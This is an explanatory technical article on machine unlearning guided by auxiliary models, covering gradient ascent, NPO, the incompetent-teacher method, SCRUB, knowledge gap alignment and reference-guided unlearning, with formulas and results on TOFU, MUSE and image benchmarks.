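# Machine unlearning guided by a second model: incompetent teachers, logit subtraction and their costs

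## Why unlearning methods bring in a second model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Most of the demand comes from privacy and copyright concerns. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to demand deletion of their data, and writers and newspapers object when a chatbot reproduces their text. Deleting the source file does not resolve either complaint, because a large language model memorises parts of its training text in its parameters.

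The *forget set* is the training data whose influence must be removed, and the *retain set* is the rest. The *original model* was trained on both. The *retrained model* is what the same training procedure would produce from the retain set alone, and the usual goal is for the *unlearned model* to behave like it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition. Training involves chance, so two runs on identical data produce different parameters. Unlearning is therefore exact only if the unlearned model's parameters follow the same probability distribution as the retrained model's. Approximate unlearning relaxes this requirement, and nearly every method for large language models is approximate.

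Retraining without the data to be forgotten is exact by definition, but a single training run for a frontier model takes millions of GPU-hours (Merchant and Levy, 2026, *Divergence Decoding*). Developers also can't always batch deletion requests. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people who ask for deletion 31 days apart under a rule that allows 30 days for each request. Splitting the data into shards, training a sub-model on each and retraining only the sub-model that a request affects would reduce the work, but it has to be set up before training, so it doesn't help with a model that already exists (Lizzo and Heck, 2026, *Unlearning in LLMs*).

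### Logits, softmax, KL divergence and distillation

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for every possible next token. After "Isaac Newton was a famous", the logits might be 2 for "physicist", 1 for "painter" and 0 for "sailor".

*Softmax* turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total: p(i) = exp(l(i)) / Σ exp(l(j)). The three scores above become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between them matter. Several methods that subtract one model's logits from another's depend on this.

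*KL divergence* measures how far a probability distribution Q is from another, P: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log(P(i)/Q(i)). It is zero when the two are identical. If P is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and Q is a fair coin, the divergence is about 0.37. Swapping P and Q changes it to about 0.51, so KL divergence is not symmetric.

*Distillation* trains a student model to match a teacher's output probabilities, usually by minimising the KL divergence between the two models' outputs. If the teacher gives a picture 70% for "cat", 25% for "lynx" and 5% for "dog", the student learns to match all three probabilities, whereas an ordinary label would give it only "cat". Distillation matters for unlearning because a student can also learn to match the predictions of a teacher that lacks some knowledge.

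### Direct fine-tuning

The cheapest approach keeps the original model and trains it a little further on a loss that rewards forgetting. Write L_f for the average prediction loss on the forget set (the negative log-probability of the correct answer) and L_r for the same quantity on the retain set. Four objectives recur as baselines:

- *Gradient ascent* minimises −L_f. Ordinary training steps down the slope of the loss; this steps up it, on the reasoning that doing so roughly reverses the learning.
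- *Gradient difference* minimises −L_f + L_r, adding normal training on retained examples.
- *KL minimisation* minimises −L_f plus the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the current model's on retain-set inputs. It ties the whole output distribution to its old shape, where gradient difference only rewards the correct answer.
- *Negative preference optimisation* (NPO), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, introduced, adapts a method that normally learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO has only the rejected ones, namely the answers in the forget set.

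With r for the ratio of the current model's probability for a forget-set answer to the original model's, the NPO loss is

L_NPO = (2/β) · average over the forget set of log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight, 2r^β / (1 + r^β). The weight is 1 at the start, when r = 1, and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes improbable. The braking is gentle at the common setting β = 0.1: an answer whose probability has fallen a hundredfold still carries a weight of 0.77. Whole sentences lose probability quickly, though, and after a fall by a factor of 10^20 the weight is 0.02. As β approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

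NPO needs a frozen copy of the original model to compute r, and the KL penalty also needs the original model's predictions. Direct fine-tuning therefore already uses a second model in a limited sense. But this copy serves only as a starting point for measuring how far the model has moved, and it contains no information about how the model should behave after unlearning.

### Two weaknesses

The loss that gradient ascent maximises has no upper bound, because the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Using a simple linear classifier, Zhang and colleagues show that the gradient for an already forgotten example stays at full size, so every further step moves the parameters by about the same amount. They also prove, for logistic regression on examples that barely overlap, that the parameters' distance from their starting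 point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO.

In language models, the result is gibberish. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, used gradient ascent with a KL penalty to make a model forget a document about Isaac Newton. After five epochs (passes through the data), the model declined to answer a question about Newton's birth. After ten, it repeated the word "Christmas" over and over, and did much the same when asked about Aristotle, whom the retain set covered. Stopping early helps if one knows when to stop. In the easiest setting that Zhang and colleagues tried, gradient ascent came closest to the retrained model at the sixth gradient step and then deteriorated sharply. They found no pattern in the right stopping time, and could identify the best step only because they had a retrained model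 to compare against.

NPO fixes much of this problem, because its loss cannot fall below zero and the model drifts slowly. So the unbounded loss alone is a weak reason to train a second model.

The other weakness, which is harder to fix, is that a small retain set cannot represent everything worth keeping. After five epochs, Ji and colleagues' model still answered correctly about Aristotle but no longer did so about Geoffrey Hinton, who did not appear in the retain documents. Unlearning also does more damage to knowledge that resembles what was removed. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) removed some invented authors from a model. Its answers about the other invented authors declined sharply, its answers about real authors declined less, and its knowledge of general facts stayed nearly intact. Outside a benchmark, developers have no ready-made retain set that matches what they want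 to remove, and Maini and colleagues expect finding one to be a problem in itself. Developers often use general-purpose text instead, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe as normal practice in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, but such text is likely to miss the related knowledge that is most at risk.

### An estimate of what to output instead

Both weaknesses come from the lack of a target. Lowering the probability of an answer doesn't specify how far that probability should fall or which other answers should gain it. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song et al., 2026) lists the substitute targets that existing objectives imply: a uniform spread over all answers, a refusal, a very low probability for the forgotten answer, or the original model's own output on retained prompts. Each is correct only where the retrained model would do the same.

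An unlearning method can suppress answers that a model retrained on only the retained data would still give. For example, a retained article might report the same fact as a deleted one, so that the retrained model gives some set of answers a probability of 0.30. If the unlearning method pushes that probability down to 0.01, the unlearned model differs from the retrained one by at least 0.29 in total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of answers. How often real deletion requests involve such overlap is an empirical question.

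The same paper writes the ideal correction as an identity. For a prompt q and an answer y,

log p_retrained(y|q) = log p_original(y|q) − Δ(y,q)

where Δ is the part of the log-probability that the forget set contributed. Nobody can compute Δ without retraining, and this is the gap that an auxiliary model fills. Some methods use one as a rough stand-in for the retrained model and distil from it. Others use one or two to approximate Δ and subtract the result. Cong and colleagues prove that if the estimate of Δ is off by at most 0.1 for every answer, apart from a constant shared by all answers, each resulting probability lands within about 22% of the right one. The guarantee is only as good as the estimate, and checking the estimate again takes a retrained model.

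### Two questions that sort the methods

*A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) separates direct fine-tuning from methods that rely on auxiliary models, while *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) groups methods by the stage at which they intervene. For methods with a second model, it helps to ask both what that model learned from and when it acts.

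| What the auxiliary model learned from | What it supplies | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or very little | The output of a model ignorant of the forget set | During training |
| Data the original model never saw | An example of how a model treats unfamiliar material | During training |
| The original model's data, plus extra passes over the forget set | An exaggerated picture of what to lower | During training or at every use |
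| Chiefly the forget set | Logits to subtract | At every use |
| Two small models, one exposed to the forget set and one not | A logit offset to add | At every use, or during training if distilled |

The answer to the first question determines how good the estimate can be, and sometimes whether the method is possible. *UCD* (2025), which uses smaller models to steer a large one, omits a standard test on the Harry Potter books because the test would have required pretraining a model from scratch without those books.

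When the guide acts affects what kind of removal a developer can claim. A guide used during training leaves one model with altered parameters. A guide applied each time the model is used leaves the original parameters unchanged, so anyone who obtains them without the guide also gets the material that was meant to be forgotten. Xu and colleagues reserve the term "behavioural suppression" for blocking an output while the underlying influence may remain recoverable. Changing the parameters makes removal possible but, as they also stress, does not prove it.

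### How to read TOFU and MUSE

Most of the numbers in this literature come from two benchmarks. In both, researchers reduce the compute needed for retraining by working at a small scale. They fine-tune an existing model on a modest dataset, so they can also fine-tune a second copy without the forget set and treat that copy as the retrained model.

TOFU, a benchmark from Maini and colleagues, contains 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, written by GPT-4. Because the authors do not exist, a model can only have learned about them from the benchmark. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10%).

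*Forget quality* is the p-value of a statistical test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) that compares the distribution of truth ratios in the unlearned model with that in the retrained model. The truth ratio for each question is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased correct one, with an adjustment for length. A high p-value means the test did not detect a difference between the two models, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. A given p-value is weaker evidence of forgetting when the forget set is smaller, because a test on fewer questions detects less. The 1% task covers two authors and has only 40 questions. Ji and colleagues report that the original model, with no unlearning, scores 0.001 on that task and 2 × 10^−19 on the 10% task.

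*Model utility* is the harmonic mean of nine scores: three measures of answer quality on each of three question sets (the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts). Because the mean is harmonic, one score near zero brings the result close to zero. In practice, the highest achievable value is well below 1. Ji and colleagues measured 0.62 for both the original and the retrained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

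MUSE, from Lee and colleagues, uses real text. In its News task, the forget set is 0.8 million tokens of BBC articles and the retain set is other BBC articles. In its Books task, the model has to forget the Harry Potter novels but keep the information about them in a fan-written wiki. *Verbatim memorisation* is the overlap between the model's continuation of a passage and the true one. *Knowledge memorisation* is the overlap between the model's answers to questions about the text and the correct answers, and the same measure on the retain set is used for utility. MUSE also tests how well utility is preserved with larger forget sets and repeated unlearning requests.

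Unlearning should not aim to reduce the two memorisation scores to zero, because the output of any model that writes fluent English and has general knowledge will overlap with a news article to some extent. On News, the retrained model scores 20.8 for verbatim memorisation and 33.1 for knowledge, compared with 58.4 and 63.9 for the original model.

*Privacy leakage* measures whether an outsider could tell that the forget set was in the training data. An attack tries to separate forget-set texts from texts the model never saw, using the probabilities the model assigns to their least likely tokens. The score is the attack's accuracy (as area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance) on the unlearned model minus its accuracy on the retrained model, divided by the latter. Lee and colleagues accept values between −5% and 5%. A large negative value means that the model still assigns the texts the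 higher probabilities typical of training data, while a large positive value indicates *over-forgetting*, in which the probabilities are so abnormally low that they also reveal that the texts were in the training data. According to *EvoMU* (2026), the attack's accuracy can vary considerably with the sample of evaluation texts, so small differences in the score deserve little weight.

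## A teacher that knows nothing: the incompetent-teacher method

The idea of distilling from an untrained model comes from image classification and predates TOFU and MUSE. A network with random weights has learned nothing about the forget set, so its output can serve as a target for forgetting. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues call such a network an *incompetent teacher* in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?* (2022), and later papers usually call their method "Bad Teacher".

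### Two teachers and one student

The method uses three networks. The *student* starts as a copy of the original model and is the only network whose parameters change. The *competent teacher* is the original model, frozen. The incompetent teacher is usually a network of the same architecture with random weights, also frozen.

The student trains on the whole forget set and a sample of the retain set, 30% of it in the image experiments. Each example x carries an unlearning label u, which is 1 for the forget set and 0 for the retain set. The loss for one example is

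L(x, u) = (1 − u) · KL(T_competent(x) ‖ S(x)) + u · KL(T_incompetent(x) ‖ S(x))

where S(x) is the student's probability distribution over the classes and each T(x) is a teacher's. The label switches one of the two terms off, so a forgotten picture moves the student towards random output and a retained picture holds it to what the original model predicted. The correct class labels don't appear anywhere in the loss. The retain term starts at zero, because the student and the competent teacher are then the same network, and it grows only if the forgetting updates disturb the student's predictions on retained pictures. In the image experiments one epoch at a low learning rate is enough.

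Chundawat and colleagues stress that they train no extra model, so their method mostly avoids the usual objection to auxiliary models, which is the compute needed to train them. The method still needs memory for two frozen networks and one additional forward pass per example.

### A loss with a floor

Suppose a classifier has ten classes and gives a forget-set picture a probability of 0.97 for its true class, with the other 0.03 spread evenly over the remaining nine. A uniform teacher gives every class 0.1. The KL loss is then

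0.1 · log(0.1 / 0.97) + 0.9 · log(0.1 / 0.0033) ≈ −0.23 + 3.06 = 2.83 nats

(a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give). The gradient of this loss with respect to the true class's logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's, here 0.97 − 0.1 = 0.87. Gradient ascent minimises log p instead, where p is the probability of the true class, and its gradient on the same logit is 1 − p. The two behave in opposite ways as forgetting proceeds:

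| Probability of the true class | KL loss to a uniform teacher | Its gradient | Gradient-ascent loss | Its gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 2.83 | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.40 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | −2.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | −0.09 | −4.61 | 0.99 |

In distillation, the gradient is largest at the start and falls to zero when the student's probability reaches the teacher's 0.1. If the student overshoots to 0.01, the gradient changes sign and the next step raises the probability. Gradient ascent barely changes a confident prediction at first, but its gradient stays near its maximum long after the model has stopped predicting the answer. The outputs of a real random network are only roughly uniform, but they are fixed, so the distillation loss still has a minimum that the student can reach.

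### Rockets, babies and seizure records

CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes, which form 20 groups of five. Chundawat and colleagues trained classifiers to predict only the group, then removed one class from a group. This is harder than removing a whole group, because the model has to stay accurate on similar pictures. With ResNet18, a small convolutional network, accuracy on rockets fell from 82% to 2% after unlearning, compared with 3% for a retrained model. Accuracy on the retained pictures fell from 85.8% to 85.1%.

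The result for babies is more informative. Babies share the group "people" with boys, girls, men and women, so a model that has never seen a baby still assigns most baby pictures to that group. The retrained model got 82% of them right and the unlearned model 77%, compared with 93% for the original. The random teacher can't be the source of that 77%, since it gives each of the 20 groups a probability of about 5%. The more likely source is the 30% retain sample, which includes about 600 pictures of other people. The competent teacher gives "people" most of the probability for these pictures, while the 500 baby pictures have a random target. One short epoch leaves the student somewhere between the two teachers.

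The second experiment removed 50 randomly chosen records from a medical dataset, in which a three-layer network assigns sensor readings to five classes related to epileptic seizures. Accuracy on those records fell from 98% to 74%, close to the retrained model's 70%. Fine-tuning on randomly drawn wrong labels, an earlier method, reduced it to 30%. Random labels are uniform on average, like the random teacher's outputs, but each label puts all the probability on one class, so the loss keeps falling until the model predicts that class with full confidence. The teacher's soft targets only train the model to be uncertain. On the retained records, however, the unlearned model's accuracy rose from 72% to 83%, while retraining left it at 72%.

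### Cheaper teachers and better-informed ones

If the teacher contributes nothing except randomness, a cheaper source of randomness should do as well. Chundawat and colleagues tested this with a larger student, ResNet34, whose original accuracy was 88% on rockets and 83% on mushrooms. They tried a smaller random network and then a generator that gives every class the same probability and adds Gaussian noise. Accuracy on the forgotten class after unlearning was:

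| Incompetent teacher | Rockets | Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, random weights | 1% | 5% |
| Smaller network, random weights | 15% | 1% |
| Random-number generator | 5% | 11% |
| *Retrained model, for comparison* | *4%* | *2%* |

All three teachers remove most of the class. The figures give no reason to prefer one, because they come from single runs and the smaller network is the worst teacher for rockets but the best for mushrooms. The results also suggest that the method hardly needs a second neural network.

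Another option is to replace the random teacher with one trained for one epoch on half of the retain set. This teacher hasn't trained on the forget set either, but it has learned something about the retained classes, so it roughly approximates the retrained model. For rockets, it brought the student's outputs closer to the retrained model's than a random teacher did, reducing the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL divergence) from 0.04 to 0.02. For mushrooms, the divergence rose from 0.04 to 0.08.

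The benefit is clearer when the forget set is an entire class of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. A model retrained without that class never predicts it, so it scores 0% on the class. A random teacher still gives the class about 10%, and its student scored 4.2%. With a teacher trained for two epochs on half of the retain set, the student scored 0%. The drawback is that the teacher now needs training, though perhaps not much. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) trains its teacher on a support set until it reaches a chosen accuracy there. Raising that threshold from 30% to 99% brought the teacher's accuracy on the forget set closer to the retrained model's but left the final unlearning results largely unchanged.

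Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Unlearning Methodology base on Stochastic Teacher Network*, kept the random teacher but separated the two halves of the loss. Their student first trains on the forget set alone, with a random network as teacher. It then trains on the remaining data, with the original model as teacher and the true labels as a second signal. On CIFAR-10, the first stage cut accuracy on cats from 49.7% to 8.1% and on dogs from 69.0% to 45.6%, while ships and horses improved slightly. This stage used no retained pictures, so nothing protected dogs, the class that most resembles cats. The second stage raised accuracy on dogs to 78.1% and left cats at 11.4%.

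Zhang, Wang and colleagues consider 11.4% a success because it is about what random guessing among ten classes would score. But their retrained model scored 0% on cats, so by the usual standard the unlearned model still predicts "cat" too often. The second stage may have contributed, because the original model presumably gives some dog pictures a small probability of "cat", and a student distilled from it on retained data learns those probabilities too. The competent teacher in the two-teacher loss could pass on such probabilities in the same way.

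### Why a random answer is usually the wrong answer

The method's main problem is that completely random output minimises the forget term of its loss. Chundawat and colleagues themselves write that neither completely random nor consistently wrong answers are desirable. A model that forgets Boeing aircraft, they point out, should still classify most pictures of them as aeroplanes, because it has seen other aeroplanes. Yet the zero retrain forgetting metric, which they propose in the same paper, measures how closely a model's output resembles the random teacher's. If a retrained model gives a picture of a baby a probability of 0.85 for "people", a student that fully matched a uniform teacher over 20 groups would give 0.05, a total variation distance of at least 0.80 from the correct output.

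The good results therefore depend on stopping before the student gets there. In an experiment on recognising activities from smartphone sensors, the forget set was one person's data. People walk and sit in similar ways, so the retrained model still classified 99.1% of that person's readings correctly. With 30% of the retain data, the student scored 98.3% after one epoch of unlearning, 94.0% after two and 91.1% after five, moving further from the retrained model each time. A developer without a retrained model to compare against would have trouble knowing when to stop, as with gradient ascent. But running too long lowers accuracy by a few points here, whereas gradient ascent can destroy the model.

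A fixed target can also make the student forget too little or too much. On a vision transformer, a larger image model, the unlearned student scored 17% on rockets and 77% on babies, while a retrained model scored 9% and 92%. Rockets are distinctive, whereas the retained pictures already taught the model much of what it needed to recognise babies. Even when accuracies are close, the models' outputs can differ. For rockets on ResNet18, the accuracies were 2% and 3%, but the average Euclidean distance between the unlearned and retrained models' probabilities was 0.67, out of a maximum of about 1.41. Random relabelling, which did badly on the seizure records, gave a similar distance, 0.70.

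The mismatch would be worse in a language model. Sampling uniformly from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens produces gibberish, but a model that had never read a particular book would still write fluent sentences about it.

Hou, Finke and Cosma (2024), in *Neural Machine Unranking*, found a setting in which the random teacher may not cause forgetting. A neural ranking model reads a query and a document and returns one relevance score, and a search engine sorts the documents by score. The model doesn't convert these scores into probabilities with a softmax, so their scale isn't fixed. Suppose the trained model scores three documents 12, 9 and 7, and must forget the first. A random network might score every document near 30. A student that matches it on the first document alone would still rank that document first.

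Ranking also lacks a natural threshold for forgetting. In a classifier with k classes, one can say that the model has forgotten an example once the probability of its true class falls below 1/k, but unnormalised scores have no equivalent threshold. Hou and colleagues' third objection is that the forget set and the retain set can overlap. Two recommended itineraries may answer the same query about a week in London. If the owner of one withdraws it, the query belongs to both sets, and the two halves of the loss act on the same learned associations. The first two objections apply only where outputs are unnormalised scores, but the third is another form of the baby problem and also applies to language models.

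### SCRUB: moving away from the original model

Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, dispensed with the ignorant teacher. Their method, SCRUB, has only one teacher, the original model. The student stays close to it on the retain set and moves away from it on the forget set. With d(x) for the KL divergence from the teacher's output to the student's, the student minimises

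a · (average of d over the retain set) + b · (average prediction loss on the retain set) − (average of d over the forget set)

where a and b are weights that the developer chooses. SCRUB thus gives up the finite target. The last term can fall without limit, as in gradient ascent. And because its only teacher is a frozen copy of the original model, SCRUB is closer to direct fine-tuning than to the incompetent-teacher method.

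Minimising all the loss terms at once made the loss oscillate, so Kurmanji and colleagues alternated between an epoch on the forget set to increase the distance and an epoch on the retain set to restore performance. They finished with extra epochs on the retain set. To remove a whole CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet, they used two epochs on the forget set and three on the retain set.

The result tends to be a very high error on the forget set. That suits a developer who wants to remove a bias or wrong labels, but where privacy is the aim it amounts to over-forgetting. Kurmanji and colleagues therefore add a *rewinding* step:

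1. Save a copy of the student after every epoch.
2. Collect validation pictures that the model never trained on, from the same classes as the forget set.
3. When training ends, measure the final student's error on these pictures.
4. Return to the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure.

If the final student misclassifies 15% of unseen cats, for instance, the procedure picks the copy that misclassifies about 15% of the forgotten cats. This provides a stopping point, which the loss lacks, without requiring a retrained model.

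Kurmanji and colleagues also ran the incompetent teacher as a baseline and concluded that it forgets poorly and damages the model. In their clearest test, they swapped the labels of 50 pictures from each of two classes, trained a model, and then made it forget those 100 pictures. On 200 test pictures from the two classes, the original ResNet confused one class with the other 92 times. Retraining reduced this to 18, SCRUB to 20 and the incompetent teacher to 27. But the incompetent teacher's student still misclassified 47% of the test pictures, against 24% for retraining and 19% for SCRUB. Most of its errors put pictures in classes other than these two, as one would expect after training on random output.

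The developers of a rival method made this comparison. No code was available at the time, so they wrote their own implementation, and they used the whole retain set because 30% of it gave high test errors. The dataset had only 100 training pictures per class. Even so, the pattern of errors fits the weakness that Chundawat and colleagues had described.

### Later results as a baseline

Bad Teacher and SCRUB now serve mainly as points of comparison. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 methods, including these two, on five image datasets and searched 300 hyperparameter configurations to make the comparison fair. It singles out two competition entries and plain fine-tuning on the retain set as the most reliable. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) still lists SCRUB among state-of-the-art methods, but none of the five methods it tests uses a teacher.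 SCRUB's forgetting can also be incomplete. In *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026), after SCRUB was used to remove one class, models still recognised 32% of that class for handwritten digits and 26% for clothing pictures, compared with 0% after retraining.

Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, tested Bad Teacher on randomly chosen pictures instead of whole classes. When the method was used to remove 10% of CIFAR-10, accuracy on the forgotten pictures was 98.6%, compared with 94.3% after retraining, so it forgot too little. With a transformer on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it came much closer to retraining (61.1% against 59.5%) and had higher test accuracy than most other methods that forgot to a similar degree. However, a membership attack scored 28% on that model, where 50% is chance, so the forgotten pictures looked far less like training data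 than pictures the model had never seen. Mirlach and colleagues conclude that unlearning should aim for the model's behaviour on unseen data, and that artificial uncertainty is a poor substitute.

The most damaging result is that a class removed by Bad Teacher can largely survive inside the network. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) took models that had unlearned one CIFAR-10 class, froze everything except the final layer, and retrained that layer on random synthetic feature vectors, without any real images. Bad Teacher's average accuracy on the removed class rose from 1% to 96%, slightly above the original model's 95%. A model trained without the class reached 33% under the same treatment, and so did SCRUB. On Tiny ImageNet, Bad Teacher reached 44% and the model trained without the class reached 39%, so the weakness varies with the data.

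Dehghani and colleagues' plots of the network's internal features suggest why CIFAR-10 was so easy to recover. After Bad Teacher, the pictures of the forgotten class still formed one tight cluster. Giving them all nearly the same target doesn't break up the cluster, so a new final layer only has to attach the old label to it. *RULER* (2026) reports a similar result on tabular data, where a single-teacher version of the method passed the output-level checks but did not fully erase the internal traces.

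## References built from data the model never saw

An unlearned model should lack only what it learned from the forget set, but a random network lacks all knowledge. The original model's performance on comparable data that it never trained on is a closer guide. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *KGA* with a German–English translation model. The model scored 47.2 BLEU (a measure from 0 to 100 of overlap with a human translation) on 100 of its own training sentences and 29.0 on unseen test sentences. A model retrained without the 100 sentences scored 31.5 on them, close to the original model's test score, which a developer can measure without retraining.

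This is harder to turn into a training target, because a new sentence and a forgotten one have different correct translations, so the model's output for one can't serve as the target for the other. Knowledge gap alignment avoids this problem by comparing distances between models, and reference-guided unlearning does so by averaging predictions over many examples.

### Knowledge gap alignment

Knowledge gap alignment (KGA) needs a small set of new data, similar to the training data but not included in it. The developer trains two auxiliary models with the same architecture as the original, A_f on the forget set and A_n on the new data. If either set is too small to produce a usable model, the developer can add some retained data or start from a pretrained language model.

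Write A_D for the original model and A* for the unlearned model, which starts as a copy of A_D. For a new example z and a forget-set example y, the *knowledge gaps* are

gap_new(z) = KL(A_D(z) ‖ A_n(z))

gap_forget(y) = KL(A*(y) ‖ A_f(y))

A_n trained on z and A_D did not. A_f trained on y, and A* should behave as if it had not. If forgetting has worked, the two gaps should be about the same size. The loss is therefore

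L = Σ |gap_forget(y) − gap_new(z)| + α · Σ KL(A*(x) ‖ A_D(x))

where the first sum runs over random pairs of y and z, the second runs over retained examples x, and α is 0.1 in the experiments. Only A* changes during training.

In a two-class task, for example, A_n might give the correct class of a new example a probability of 0.95 while A_D gives it 0.80, a gap of 0.14. On a forget-set example, A_f might give 0.95 and A* might start at 0.93, a gap of 0.004. Training then lowers A*'s probability until this gap is also 0.14, which happens at 0.80.

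The loss depends on the size of the gap but not its direction. If A* had started at 0.97, above A_f's 0.95, the gradient from this example would have raised the probability further, although the gap in that direction can never exceed 0.05. The formula allows such cases, though other examples may outweigh them because all examples update the same parameters.

KGA also has a stopping rule that needs no retrained model. Before training, the developer measures the difference between the average gaps on the two datasets. Training stops when that difference has shrunk to a set fraction of its initial value (10% in the experiments).

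### Contracts, translations and chat

Wang and colleagues tested KGA on sorting contract provisions into 13 types, on translation, and on replying in a conversation. Their main models had 67 to 91 million parameters, and each forget set held about 100 examples. The scores on the forget set were:

| Model | Contracts (F1) | Translation (BLEU) | Chat (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2 | 47.2 | 15.6 |
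| Retrained | 95.5 | 31.5 | 29.5 |
| KGA | 96.4 | 29.4 | 29.4 |
| Incompetent teacher | 17.1 | 0.0 | 58,000 |
| Sharded retraining (five shards) | 94.6 | 21.6 | 43.1 |

F1 combines precision and recall. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The aim is to match the retrained model. KGA comes closest on two of the three tasks and ties for closest with the sharded model on contracts. The incompetent teacher's student could no longer translate the forgotten sentences at all, although it still scored 28.1 on the test set, against 28.4 for KGA and 28.6 for retraining.

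The differences on individual sentences were larger than these averages. For each forgotten translation, Wang and colleagues also measured how far the perplexity was from the retrained model's, as a fraction of the retrained model's perplexity. The mean was 0.91 for KGA and 0.80 for the sharded model, even though the sharded model was much further from the retrained model in BLEU. KGA also had side effects in the chat task, where it lowered the probability of 70% of the test replies. Retraining lowered the probability of 49%, about what chance would produce.

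Another experiment grouped the training sentences for translation into five levels of difficulty, based on how well the original model translated them, and removed 100 sentences from each level. Retraining lowered the scores on the removed sentences. KGA lowered them for the easier groups but raised them for the two hardest. This happens because each forgotten example is randomly paired with many new ones during training, and the sum of absolute differences between their gaps is smallest when the forgotten example's gap equals the median gap of the new ones. KGA therefore moves every example towards a typical level of unfamiliarity, regardless of its difficulty.

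When the forget set was every sentence pair with "sister" in the English translation, the results looked more like a real lack of knowledge. The retrained model translated *Schwester*, which can mean "sister" or "nurse", as "Nurse", and KGA's model translated it as "Girl".

### An average over held-out pictures

Mirlach and colleagues dispense with both of KGA's extra training runs. Their method, reference-guided unlearning (ReGUn), is for image classifiers. It requires a labelled held-out set, which in their experiments was about 9% of the dataset, reserved before the original model was trained. Each step of unlearning works as follows:

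1. Draw a batch of pictures from the forget set.
2. Draw a held-out batch with the same number of pictures from each class.
3. Run a frozen copy of the original model on the held-out batch and average its predictions into a single distribution, q.
4. Update the model on the loss λ_f · KL(q ‖ p(x)), averaged over the forget-set pictures x, plus λ_r times the ordinary prediction loss on a batch of retained pictures.

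Here p(x) is the current model's prediction, and the two weights λ_f and λ_r balance forgetting against accuracy.

Mirlach and colleagues compare methods by averaging their absolute differences from the retrained model on four measures: accuracy on retained, forgotten and test pictures, and the success of a membership attack. They tested ten methods in two main settings, each with three sizes of forget set. ReGUn had the smallest average gap in four of these six cases and the second smallest in the other two. With a transformer on Tiny ImageNet and 10% of the data to forget, its gap was 3.1 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for the next best method and 7.0 for the incompetent teacher. The membership attack on ReGUn's model scored 49.9%, almost exactly chance. But the model's test accuracy was 52.7%, well below the retrained model's 59.3% and lower than the 55.7% of the incompetent teacher's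 student.

A random batch of 128 CIFAR-10 pictures contains about 13 from each class, so the reference q gives every class a probability of roughly 10%, even if the frozen model is certain about each picture. A retrained model classifies 94% of the forgotten pictures correctly, yet the target for a forgotten cat picture gives "cat" a probability of only about 10%, much as a uniform teacher would. The retrained model's predictions would match q if averaged over the batch, but the loss compares q with the prediction for each picture separately. ReGUn's good results on random deletions must therefore depend heavily on the retain term and on tuning, which keep the model from reaching its target.

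Results from Khosrowshahli, Asobiela and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning*, fit this reading. They trained CIFAR-10 models towards either a uniform distribution or the average prediction on held-out images. The held-out reference came closer to retraining when the forget set was 10% of the data (an average gap of 2.2 against 2.5), and the uniform one came closer when it was 50% (6.8 against 9.2). The two targets should be nearly the same with ten balanced classes, so it is unsurprising that neither is consistently better.

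### Does a better teacher help?

The frozen original model has trained on the forget set, which seems a poor qualification for a reference. Mirlach and colleagues therefore tried four other models in its place. One was the online student, meaning the model as it currently stands during unlearning. Two were moving averages of the student's parameters, with decay factors of 0.99 and 0.999 (a higher factor makes the average change more slowly). The last was a model retrained without the forget set, which no developer would have in practice. The average gaps to retraining, in percentage points, were:

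| Teacher | CIFAR-10, forget 1% | 10% | 50% | Tiny ImageNet, forget 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen original | 1.49 | 1.99 | 1.64 | 4.68 | 3.00 | 1.34 |
| Online student | 1.47 | 2.28 | 1.74 | 4.75 | 3.23 | 1.79 |
| Moving average, 0.99 | 1.56 | 2.41 | 1.62 | 5.06 | 3.08 | 1.54 |
| Moving average, 0.999 | 1.58 | 2.85 | 1.72 | 4.90 | 3.10 | 1.53 |
| Retrained | 1.70 | 2.02 | 1.54 | 5.76 | 3.00 | 1.36 |

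The frozen model is best or tied for best in four of the six columns and close to the best in the others. The retrained teacher brought no consistent gain, despite the extra compute needed to train it. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between the three random seeds, so the table doesn't show that the frozen model is a better teacher.

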